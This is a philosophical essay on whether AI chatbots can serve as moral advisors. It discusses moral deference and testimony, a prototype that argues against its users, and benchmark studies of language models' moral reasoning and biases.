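Marta would describe her problem and her own view of it. A Stoic mentor might ask which parts of the situation she can control, and an Aristotelian might ask what a good daughter would do without neglecting everything else. She would hear conflicting guidance instead of a single recommendation, and she would still have to work out her own answer and discuss it with other people.

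Volkman and Gabriels prefer a machine that discusses moral questions to one that gives verdicts because of a version of the problem of the criterion. People need moral knowledge to tell good moral advice from bad, but they usually ask for advice because they lack some of that knowledge. Volkman and Gabriels think nobody can know that a machine gives the right answers without already knowing what those answers are.

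They discuss AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought one of its moves was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A moral advisor might make similar discoveries. But Go has rules for deciding who has won. If an advisor told Marta that she had a duty never to see her mother again, there would be no comparable way to tell whether this was a moral insight or a malfunction.

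Obedience to existing rules is not an adequate test either. Volkman and Gabriels point out that Rosa Parks broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and again by refusing to pay the fine. An advisor that insisted on compliance with existing laws and norms would have told her to give up the seat.

Still, people can sometimes recognise a right answer they didn't already know, just as students often follow a proof they could never have found. Marta can check an advisor's facts, try it on easy cases, and notice if its advice ignores her mother's illness. These checks require some moral knowledge, but much less than she would need to solve the problem alone. Recognising good advice is harder for John, because the prejudice that makes him need it would also make him reject it. The same difficulty affects the choice of experts to set an advisor's limits, since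 whoever appoints them has to know which people judge well.

Consulting several mentors lets users compare more views. If the Stoic and Buddhist mentors disagree, Marta learns that the question is harder than she thought, but not which mentor is right. Viktor would benefit only if he were willing to talk to a mentor from outside his church.

### A prototype that disagrees with its users

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that is designed to give users an opposing view in bitter disputes over subjects such as immigration, abortion and war. Following Mill, they think that people can learn from an opponent who is right, partly right or completely wrong, since even a mistaken objection can help people understand their own position. They want users to become clearer about what they value, whether or not they change their minds.

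A user might choose immigration as a topic and narrow it to whether her country should accept more refugees. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct or confirm. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the values he won't compromise on and his main reason for disagreeing. The program finalizes this profile before the debate starts, so the opponent is less likely to drift towards agreeing with her or simply contradict whatever she says.

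Another agent then argues with her from the opponent's point of view. It also asks questions to try to establish whether they disagree about facts, such as the effect of immigration on wages, or about which values matter most. Finally, several models analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed, which moral considerations came up, and how much "epistemic humility" she displayed, meaning how far she admitted uncertainty and took objections seriously. This last measure is a questionable guide to good moral thinking, because some moral certainty is justified. For example, someone who conceded nothing to a defender of slavery might score poorly.

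Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, or become more stubborn when they feel attacked. They might prefer arguing with software to talking to people who disagree with them, which is harder. The underlying model might also have political biases that make its imaginary opponents too similar. The prototype runs on Llama-3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and can't search for evidence, so it may fail to challenge a false claim about refugee numbers.

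Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether their form of structured disagreement makes anyone clearer about their values. They suggest that, if it does, general AI assistants could switch to it when a conversation turns to a contested moral question. That would reach many people who would never look for software that disagrees with them.

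## Can a person improve morally by taking an advisor's word?

A program that argues with its users makes them do some of the thinking. But many people who ask a chatbot for advice just want an answer, and they can accept it without further thought. Philosophers call it deference when a person holds a moral view because an advisor said so, without relying on their own grasp of the reasons.

Suppose Nadia looks after her father, who has dementia. Every few days he asks where her mother is. Her mother died two years ago, and whenever Nadia tells him this, he grieves as if hearing it for the first time. She asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to say that her mother is out shopping. The chatbot replies that it would not be wrong, and Nadia believes it.

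Philosophers discussed taking someone's word on moral questions, under the name "moral testimony", before chatbots could answer such questions. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York who relies on a phone to find a restaurant, but Howell thinks there would be something wrong with relying on Google Morals this way, even if people knew its answers were reliable.

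Whether someone is deferring depends on why they still hold a belief, whatever first prompted it. If the chatbot's answer leads Nadia to see for herself why the lie is acceptable, and she now believes it for that reason, she is no longer deferring. Some kinds of deference are more troubling than others. Hardly anyone would object if Nadia relied on the chatbot for facts about memory loss. Howell is a little more troubled by people who ask an advisor to weigh values they already hold, as when someone who believes in both honesty and honouring her parents asks a priest whether to tell them they were bad parents. He is most troubled by people who take their basic values from the advisor, as Nadia would if she had to ask whether her father's grief mattered at all.

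### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) focuses on moral claims made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting such claims, but thinks they usually do not gain moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

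Suppose Nadia's father is lucid one morning and asks whether she has sold his house, which she has. If she understands that lying about her mother was acceptable because the truth caused him fresh grief each time and he could do nothing with it, she can see that the house is different. He may remember the answer and have views about what should happen to the money. If Nadia knows only that the chatbot approved of the earlier lie, she may lie again, or she will have to ask the chatbot again.

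Hills compares moral understanding to practical skills, which people learn mainly by practising. She also thinks understanding is necessary for moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told her it was right may have good motives, unlike Kant's self-interested shopkeeper. But she does not choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so Hills denies that it has moral worth.

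Howell disagrees. He imagines that Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally got her belief from the priest, but he is not her reason for being honest. This seems correct, and it means people can act on advice without merely obeying the advisor. Arpaly would still want Sally to respond to whatever makes lying wrong.

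Advisors can also give reasons. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) points out that someone can learn from another person both that an act is wrong and that it is wrong because it is cruel. Textbooks and lectures help people understand physics in much the same way. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Chatbots usually explain their answers rather than giving the bare verdicts that Hills discusses. But Nadia could take the explanation on trust too, and repeat it to her brother without being able to apply it to the house.

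### Character, practice and doing one's share

Howell thinks that a lack of understanding is only part of the problem. One of his characters, Urkel, knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google Morals whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. Once he has the answer, he can explain and defend everything that follows from it. Another character, Ursula, is poor at explaining her actions, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Urkel understands more, but most people would rather have Ursula as a friend.

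Howell's explanation is that a virtue combines beliefs, feelings and dispositions to act, and that testimony reliably supplies only the belief. Someone who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it without wanting to hear it. Similarly, a man who learns that he should give to the needy may know it but not want to give, or may give and resent the loss. Howell argues that the resulting belief and action bypass the person's character, though he does not claim that deferring is wrong. Sometimes, as with Urkel, the need to ask also shows that something was already missing.

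Hills replies that people who make up their own minds can also be unmoved by their moral beliefs. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. And people sometimes want to help after someone tells them they should. This is a good reply to the claim that only deference leaves people unmoved. Howell could still be right that deference does so more often, but that is an empirical claim that imaginary cases cannot settle.

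Landes and colleagues draw on two further arguments against deference. Roger Crisp argues that it conflicts with practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a situation requires. Virtues need practice, as playing an instrument does, and people who take a verdict on trust miss a chance to practise. Iskra Fileva thinks that communities work out their moral views together and that each member owes it to the others to contribute. People who leave the thinking to others are free-riding, and they are less likely to notice when a priest, parent or philosopher is mistaken.

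Fileva's worry seems more serious for chatbots than for priests. A priest with a mistaken view about dementia may mislead a parish, but a widely used chatbot could give the same bad advice to many thousands of families, some of whom need to be able to tell that it is bad. But Fileva objects to deference in many cases, not all, so Nadia could do her share by thinking hard about the questions she judges well. The argument also concerns what people owe their community, so it does not show that someone who defers cannot improve.

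### When deferring is the responsible choice

Sliwa denies that anything is wrong with moral testimony as such. She describes a couple whose families have both offered to help pay for their wedding. The bride's family is poorer and has offered less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents for more, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. This seems sensible, because the couple would benefit if the answer were yes, and the friend is therefore more likely to judge fairly. If they think further after hearing the advice, they may only talk themselves out of it.

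Some people are also better than others at making particular moral distinctions. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which takes experience. Hills quotes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. When women tell him that a man is sexist and he cannot see why, he does better to believe them. By trusting people with more experience, he may also learn to recognise such cases himself.

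Sliwa thinks some cases of moral deference seem odd because of something other than the deference itself. Sam sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he does, he is right to take his friend's advice. Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend said so. Her mistake is to rely on one person's word about a controversial question, when an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite, just as one art expert's opinion would not settle whether a disputed painting was a real Monet. Susan avoids responsibility by asking her mother for advice so that she can blame her mother if things go badly.

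Sliwa's point about controversy means that chatbots can give their users only limited help, since people are especially likely to want help with questions that others disagree about. Nadia's question may be one of these. Her trust is reasonable only if she has some evidence that the chatbot judges such questions well.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable, and sometimes morally required. According to a summary of his argument in *Moral Deference*, this is because people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If the chatbot is more likely than Nadia to be right, insisting on her own judgement would expose her father to greater risk for the sake of her own development. Sliwa similarly thinks that someone deserves blame if she ignores reliable advice because she wants the moral credit for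 deciding alone.

These are strong reasons to defer in some cases, but they don't show that deferring makes anyone morally better. Sliwa compares someone who acts on moral advice to a poor swimmer who calls on a friend to rescue a child. Calling the friend is the right thing to do, but it doesn't make her a better swimmer. Hills can accept this too. She treats moral understanding as an ideal but thinks some people should do as they are told, just as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine should not copy a moderate drinker.

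### Who answers for a machine's advice?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot give testimony because no one can hold a machine responsible for what it produces. A friend who gives bad advice, by contrast, can explain himself or apologise. The paper relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and acting accordingly. For example, a two-year-old who says the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run, has not understood that commitment.

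Brandom also discusses a parrot that squawks "that is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI, and that a machine's output justifies a belief only where some person answers for it. They call the resulting problem the testimony gap, where either nobody vouches for the output or someone has to vouch for an answer they may be unable to check.

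A person can vouch for a machine without knowing exactly how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed the machine over time and found it reliable. Specialists at a memory clinic might vouch in this way for software that answers a limited range of questions about dementia care. Vouching for a general chatbot would be much harder, because nobody can check its advice on every moral question users might ask.

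Sparrow and Flenady sometimes say that outputs no one vouches for are worthless as evidence, which seems too strong. The parrot's squawk is evidence that something red is nearby, and a chatbot's verdict would be evidence too if Nadia had good reason to think such verdicts were usually right. But she would then have to answer for her belief herself. If her brother objected that she was deceiving their father, "the AI said so" would be an excuse and not a justification. If a friend had given her the advice, she could at least ask him to help her defend it.

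Yang argues in *Against Moral Deference* (2026) that AI systems' inability to bear responsibility has an advantage: it gives users a strong incentive to keep the final say, and they can learn from cases where they disagree with the machine. Some users will do this, but others will treat the chatbot as Susan treats her mother, and it will not object to being blamed.

### Telling people and getting them to see

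Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from someone else, deference to an authority and inspiration. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. If he tells Sonja and she believes him because she trusts him, she learns by deference. If he points at the window and she turns round and sees the rain, she learns by inspiration. Either way she knows that it is raining, but if she then discovered that Rahij was a habitual liar, she would have reason to doubt it only if she had taken his word for it.

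Inspiration can come even from someone who is not serious. In another example, Sonja, a biologist, and Rahij have a running joke that each other's statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her think about her latest paper, and she realises she has made a mistake. A chatbot likewise does not need sincere beliefs to help someone notice something. Inspiration therefore avoids much of the testimony gap. Once Nadia sees for herself why a lie would be kind, she can answer for that view, though she may still need someone to vouch for the facts behind it.

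Landes and colleagues conclude that developers should build "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". They regard exhaustive designs, which leave moral decisions to the software, as the purest authority machines. They also count auxiliary designs as authority machines, because these apply the user's values without encouraging her to question them. They approve of the Socratic advisor, which questions the user's reasoning, and of iSAGE, the proposed model of a person's own values, because both are supposed to prompt reflection.

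This classification is too neat, partly because, as Landes and colleagues themselves say, a plain assertion can inspire users who treat it as something to think about. An auxiliary advisor could tell Marta, who was deciding whether to fly to her mother's birthday party, that its answer depended on whether she put her family slightly ahead of the environment. That might make her think harder than a list of questions would. Conversely, she might obey iSAGE because it seemed to know her so well. Landes and colleagues worry that people will defer to auxiliary advisors because they already trust their own values. The same worry applies to iSAGE, which gets its values from the user's own record.

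An inspiration machine also needs some credibility. Suppose Rahij jokingly asks Sonja whether she ran the right statistical tests, and she laughs. She has good reason to check if the same question comes from Billy, who has extensive training in statistics. Developers would have to get users to take the output seriously without treating it as the final word. This is difficult because Billy's expertise also gives Sonja a reason to suspect a mistake before she checks.

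### Leading questions

An advisor that only asks questions can still tell people what to think. Landes and colleagues acknowledge this with the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?". A chatbot might ask Nadia, "Do you really want to make him lose her all over again?" She can easily tell which answer it favours, and she may accept it as uncritically as she would a verdict.

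A leading question may be harder to resist than a verdict. In *Changing Minds and Hearts*, a later paper on moral advice, Sliwa describes how speakers can change what others believe by taking something for granted. If someone says she has to collect her child from nursery, her listeners learn that she has a child without being told so directly. In its question to Nadia, the chatbot takes for granted that telling her father the truth inflicts a loss on him, though someone else might describe it as treating him with respect. If the chatbot had stated its view openly, Nadia would have been more likely to notice that she could disagree.

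One way to test whether Nadia has deferred to the chatbot is to discredit it. Suppose she learns that when users lean towards telling the truth, it asks them, "Doesn't he deserve your honesty?" If she loses confidence in her view, she was probably relying on the chatbot's apparent opinion. If she can still explain why the lie is better for her father, she was not. A better question for the chatbot to ask would be what her father does in the hour after she tells him the truth, because the answer depends on knowledge of him that only Nadia has.

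### From understanding to motivation

Landes and colleagues claim that inspiration improves people's motives, but their argument supports a different claim, that it helps people understand moral reasons. In the rain example, seeing the rain gives Sonja a reason to stay at home only if she minds getting wet, and looking out of the window does not make her mind it more. To reach their conclusion, Landes and colleagues also need the doubtful premise that better judgement brings better motivation.

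They suggest that Socratic questioning improves motives indirectly, by making people more sensitive to moral features they would otherwise ignore. This is plausible, but only for someone who already cares. If Nadia had always hurried out of the room after answering her father, a question about what happened in the next hour might make her stay and see how upset he was.

Sliwa gives a better account of how advice might change feelings. In one of her examples, Sara has given up a demanding job to look after two toddlers. When her partner John comes home wanting her attention, she feels irritated, and then guilty about her irritation. A friend remarks that Sara works all day too. Sara begins to think of her day as work. Her guilt eases, and her vague resentment becomes a sense that John takes her for granted.

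On Sliwa's account, the friend has given Sara a new perspective, which affects what she notices, what she considers important and how she feels. If advice can do this, Howell is wrong to think that testimony is so unlikely to bring the appropriate feelings. But feeling differently is not always a moral improvement. Sara may be right to resent John, but her resentment does not make her care more about anyone else. John would be a better example of moral enhancement if, after hearing the same remark, he started to notice how tired Sara was and wanted to help.

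Sliwa's account also makes it harder to separate inspiration from authority. Hills suggests that some testimony works by giving listeners a reason to investigate for themselves. Sliwa thinks this leaves out Sara's trust in her friend's moral judgement, which leads her to adopt the new perspective. Sara partly defers to her friend and partly sees for herself. Sliwa accepts that a perspective can hide as much as it reveals, so it matters whom people trust to provide one. A chatbot that had heard only Sara's side might give her a perspective that is unfair to John.

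### Deferring out of concern for someone

Deference can come from a good motive. Howell describes Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgement, so he consults Google Morals about every moral question and follows its answers. Howell grants that Gary has an important virtue, because he wants correct moral beliefs and is good at getting them. But Howell thinks Gary's actions reflect only that virtue, not others such as honesty or selflessness. Sliwa is more generous, and thinks that someone who seeks reliable advice because she wants to get things right has already done something morally worthy.

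Nadia's motive may be better than Gary's. She asked the chatbot because she could not bear to hurt her father again and was afraid of wronging him by lying. Her concern for him also explains why she followed the advice. Landes and colleagues are right that merely conforming to advice does not improve anyone, but conforming is not evidence that a person lacks good motives.

But Nadia had this motive before she asked, so the advice did not give it to her. Perhaps the motive will grow stronger. When she says her mother is out shopping, her father relaxes and talks about the market where they met. Nadia starts to enjoy these conversations and becomes more patient with him. Hills allows for something like this when she says that trusting a reliable advisor could be a first step towards virtue. But if Nadia consults the chatbot before every difficult conversation, she might come to think mostly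 about whether she is following its instructions.

### Self-government and the choice of an adviser

The Kantian objection that Liu and colleagues describe applies even if the advice is good and the user means well, because relying on the advisor makes her "heteronomous", or ruled from outside rather than by her own reason. Giubilini and Savulescu could answer that their advisor applies principles that users chose for themselves. Liu and colleagues are unconvinced, because the advisor would have only a "transient and noisy snapshot" of those principles, and they think the user would still be taking advice from someone else.

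Howell doubts that deference threatens autonomy. A person can freely decide to defer, and afterwards she is still free to do right or wrong. Outside influences affect everything people do, so if depending on them destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. This answers the charge that deference makes people unfree, but Kant also requires that people's moral principles come from their own reason. Nadia may still meet this requirement, because her principle is that she should not hurt her father needlessly, and she asks only how to apply it.

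The Kantian objection is stronger when someone hands over her moral decisions altogether. Sliwa imagines Maria, who has so little self-confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks Maria has given up as an agent, and that it would be just as troubling if her husband decided how she dressed and what she ate. Someone could easily rely on a chatbot in the same way.

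Sartre objects that nobody can really hand over a moral decision. His young man, torn between the war and his mother, would still have to pick a priest and then decide whether to obey him. Liu and colleagues quote him as concluding that "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice". On this view, Maria is still choosing every time she obeys her husband. Sartre and the Kantian could both be right about her, since she may be responsible for a decision she has not thought through.

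Liu and colleagues add that existentialists would object to asking users for their principles in advance, because existentialists think people create their principles by acting. On this view, an advisor that treats principles as fixed would encourage users to be inauthentic. The objection applies most clearly to software that asks for a list of values. Nadia never gave the chatbot such a list, and she still has to decide what to say when her father next asks about her mother.

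Sartre's young man at least knows what sort of advice to expect from his priest. Nadia probably used whichever chatbot was already on her phone, without knowing what moral views its developer had trained it to express. To choose her adviser responsibly, she needs to know how well it reasons about moral questions.

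## Is the moral reasoning of today's AI good enough to learn from?

How good the chatbot's reasoning has to be depends on how Nadia uses it. If she simply adopts its verdicts, they need to be right more often than her own would be on the questions she asks, since a chatbot could be right about nine moral questions in ten and still give bad advice about dementia.

An AI's moral answers don't have to be right every time if a person uses them to help her think. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an advisor can help someone with a hard moral choice without being sure of the right answer. As Mill thought, even a mistaken view can help a person understand her own.

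A consistent bias would be harder to deal with than occasional mistakes. Suppose a chatbot nearly always asks about honesty and rarely about distress. Nadia would have no reason to object to any particular question, but after a year she might think of honesty first whenever her father asked her something. Like a mistaken verdict, the bias would reach everyone who used the chatbot for advice.

Reliability and slant are both hard to measure. *Limitations of Computational Morality* contrasts chatbots with cancer-detection systems, which developers can test for safety because they have one job. A chatbot may serve as a partner, a therapist or an advisor, and it is unclear how to test it in all these roles. Doctors also usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, but no test will show whether Nadia was right to lie.

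Researchers have mostly compared models' moral judgements with people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that they focused on whether models match human judgements about carefully curated scenarios. This is a reasonable check for serious errors, but it can't show that people could learn anything from a model, because a model with a perfect score would only repeat what people already think.

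### Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict

Galatolo and colleagues tried to test the reasoning itself. On their account, a good moral assistant lists the options and their likely consequences, works out what abstract values require in the situation, and checks each option against those requirements. For Nadia, the value of care might yield "don't make him grieve again for nothing", which the lie about shopping satisfies. Respect for a parent might yield "don't treat him like a child", which the lie arguably violates. Their account includes no step for combining these results, so Nadia would still have to decide which matters more. That suits an assistant that leaves the decision to the user, but people often want help weighing the considerations.

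The AMAeval benchmark tests whether models can derive a requirement from a value and apply that requirement to an action. Models had to grade examples of such reasoning, which human judges had also graded, and then produce their own. Qwen 2.5-32B had the highest overall score, 62.2 out of 100, just ahead of Gemma 3-12B. Models were generally worse at deriving requirements than at applying them. For instance, 98% of Gemma 3-12B's applications passed, compared with 80% of its derivations. For 14 of the 18 models, fewer than 56% of derivations passed.

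These percentages are less precise than they look. A smaller AI model graded the models' own reasoning, and in a test it agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time on each task. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and models that reason at length before answering, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Models may well continue to struggle, though, to work out what a principle like "be loyal" requires in a particular situation. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral competence in AI, similarly criticizes existing tests for measuring what models appear to value but not whether they can apply moral principles to specific cases.

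*MoReBench* (2025) is larger and includes closed models. Its 1,000 scenarios range from a friend's unappealing home-cooked meal to an AI agent that could get medicine to sick children by bending reporting rules. A group of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, such as mentioning a particular person's interests or not recommending something illegal. They weighted each criterion from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (a critically important point). A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and commits none of the faults, and 0 if it does the reverse.

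This method can reward good reasoning for either side of a dilemma. To check this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Since these were the experts' best efforts in about 500 words each, a model can score well below 1 without reasoning badly.

The table gives the percentage of criteria that some of the 14 models met, all of them from 2025.

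| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Helping the user decide | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

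The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on AI chess tutors with worse play at their next tournament. Claude scored low on helping the user partly because it planned a "nuanced compromise" without saying what it would be. For Nadia, a compromise could be the worst option, because telling her father the truth on some days and lying on others would both deceive him and make him grieve.

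However, these scores are for the notes a model produces before it answers, and for closed models usually only for a summary of those notes, whereas Nadia would read the answer. The quality of the notes correlated only weakly with the quality of the answer (0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length), and neither correlation was statistically significant. In several model families the smallest model did best, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps. So the table is better evidence about the models' notes than about their advice.

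MoReBench also found almost no relationship between models' moral reasoning and their performance on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. A model that excels at mathematics may therefore not be equally good at moral advice, though a sample of 14 models is too small to be sure.

### Reasoning or rhetoric?

A model might also produce impressive moral arguments that have little to do with its verdicts. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Other AI models then sorted more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for social rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

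About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4 and only about a fifth at the top two stages. By contrast, 86% of the models' responses were at the top two. Small models did nearly as well as large ones, and each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that companies have trained models to sound like people with mature moral views without giving them the reasoning behind those views.

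The high stages are weak evidence for this. An advisor that reasons differently from the average adult may simply be reasoning better, and it doesn't need to develop through the lower stages as children do. A model that stays at the same stage across cases may also still attend to the details of each, although Kasat and colleagues infer that it doesn't. One response could defend stealing the drug by appealing to the right to life, and another could defend telling the patient by appealing to his right to decide about his treatment. Both would be at a high stage, but their reasoning would differ. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity, because companies reward models for talking about rights and universal principles, and Kohlberg's highest stages consist largely of such talk.

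More worryingly, they found that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps between reasons and choices. The two broadly matched in most models, and the large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, had the smallest gaps.

How much such a mismatch matters depends again on what the user wants. Galatolo and colleagues observe that the validity of moral reasoning doesn't depend on where it came from. If a chatbot gives Nadia a good argument that her father can do nothing with the truth, she can learn from it even if something else produced the verdict. But if she defers to the verdict because the argument impressed her, she is assuming that the argument produced the verdict, and it may not have.

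### Slants that models share

Many models seem to share some biases. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, whose work supplied some of MoReBench's cases, reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. The models they tested, which are now old, favoured inaction more than people did, and most also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. When Nadia asked whether it would be wrong to lie, the chatbot said no. If it had this bias, it might also have said no if she had asked whether she was allowed to lie. Asking a question both ways is an easy check, but few people would think of it.

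Models also seem to do worse when people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas. The models' judgements matched people's when people broadly agreed, but did not capture the range of human opinion on divisive cases, and their responses drew on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. But someone asking for advice usually won't know which values to request, since noticing them is part of what she needs help with.

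More recent models have slants too. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine companies made about 29,000 choices between pairs of acts, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Acts related to authority had the highest average rating in eight of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and acts related to sanctity had the lowest in all ten. The gap between the two averaged 47 points. On the usual Elo scale, that means a model would rank an authority-related act above a sanctity-related one about 57% of the time.

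This slant is small and may not be a mistake, because sanctity may deserve less weight. But consulting a second chatbot would do little to correct it. Someone like Viktor, whose church cares a lot about purity, might also find every mainstream advisor slightly unsympathetic without being able to say why.

Research on AI moral reasoning lags behind the models people consult. *Do large language models rank moral values?* appeared in November 2026 but tested GPT-5.2 and four other models between January and April. The researchers also had to switch off the models' extended reasoning, because they needed the probability of each possible next word and could not extract it after extended reasoning.

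There is also evidence that models compare well with ordinary people. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) looks at options beyond the two that a dilemma presents. On its ethics criteria, GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83 and humans scored 74. On practical wisdom, Claude scored 69 and humans scored 59. Nadia could use a third option when her father asks where her mother is. She could say "tell me about her", which neither deceives him nor breaks the news again. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the leading models already show considerable competence in applying moral norms, and that nothing obvious prevents AI from eventually matching humans.

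On this evidence, a good chatbot can probably teach most people something about a moral problem, if only by mentioning a consideration or an option they had missed. There is less reason to accept its verdicts, especially on questions that divide people, because the tests provide the least evidence about those.

### If moral truths don't form one system

Better training might fix many of these faults, but the philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that it will work as well for morality as it does elsewhere. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the world has a "relatively simple web of truth". If truths fit together, a model can use the ones it has to fill gaps in its training data and correct errors. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can reject a text that puts Prague west of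 Paris.

Queloz thinks that moral truths may not fit together like this. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be false, but Nadia's beliefs that she ought to be honest with her father and that she ought to spare him may both be true. If she lies, her duty to be honest remains, and she may rightly regret deceiving him even though she would do it again.

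A model that treated every contradiction as an error would learn a more consistent morality than the real one. It would also have less guidance in new cases, because knowing how to resolve one conflict wouldn't show how to resolve a different one.

Utilitarians and Kantians reject Queloz's premise because they think a single principle or a consistent set of duties lies behind the apparent conflicts. Even if Queloz is right about values, the reasons behind one moral judgment often apply to similar cases. The reason the lie about Nadia's mother was acceptable, for example, also helps explain why a lie about the house would not be. People learn to judge such cases from examples, without a complete system, and a model might too. Queloz claims only that the less systematic moral questions are, the harder they will be for AI, which seems right.

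Queloz also concludes that users have to do more of the deciding themselves. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, each better in some respects. An advisor could list every consideration, but the person would still have to discover which matter most to her. Queloz distinguishes the question of what is to be done, which someone else can answer, from that of what *I* should now do, which only the person acting can answer, though he accepts that advice can inform her decision. In a way this applies to all advice, as Sartre's young man found, but Queloz thinks the person's own judgement has a larger role when values conflict.

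Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argues that if deliberation is personal, that counts in favour of general advisors and against those tailored to the individual, like iSAGE. Her worry about advisors that extrapolate from a user's past helps to explain why. Nadia may be about to discover that she cares more about her father's peace of mind than about honesty, and no record of her earlier choices would show this.

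In his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops her argument but adds that general advisors have limits too. One such limit seems to follow from his original argument. If there is no correct general ranking of honesty and kindness, a general advisor that recommends the lie still has to rank them somehow, and Nadia may have no reason to share its ranking. If the advisor declines to rank them, it leaves her with the hardest part of the problem.

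Listing the values at stake can still be useful. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that generates 100 considerations about a situation, removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and labels the rest as supporting or opposing the action. He thinks AI is already better than people at producing such lists. But GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training data, so Kaleido's relevance scores largely reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in a similar situation. GPT-4 can mention a value often even if that value isn't important to Nadia.

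If moral truths are not systematic, a general advisor seems the better choice for someone who wants to think, provided that it presents the conflict instead of hiding it behind a verdict. A personalised advisor could still help people keep to values they have already settled on, though they don't always know whether they have.

### Who sets the advisor's outlook?

Even an advisor that only lists considerations isn't neutral, because it has to put one of them first. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses the view that any AI giving moral advice implicitly takes a position on whether moral facts exist independently of human attitudes. If developers treat the AI as a "moral microscope" that detects such facts, they may mistake its biases for discoveries. Compromise between values isn't neutral either, since it can weaken constraints that ought to be firm.

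Queloz describes one way that training shapes a chatbot's outlook. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers and pick the better one, judging, for instance, which is more helpful, honest and harmless. A separate model learns to predict these preferences, and the company uses its predictions to adjust the chatbot. Someone rating two answers to Nadia's question would have to decide whether "harmless" meant protecting her father from grief or from deception.

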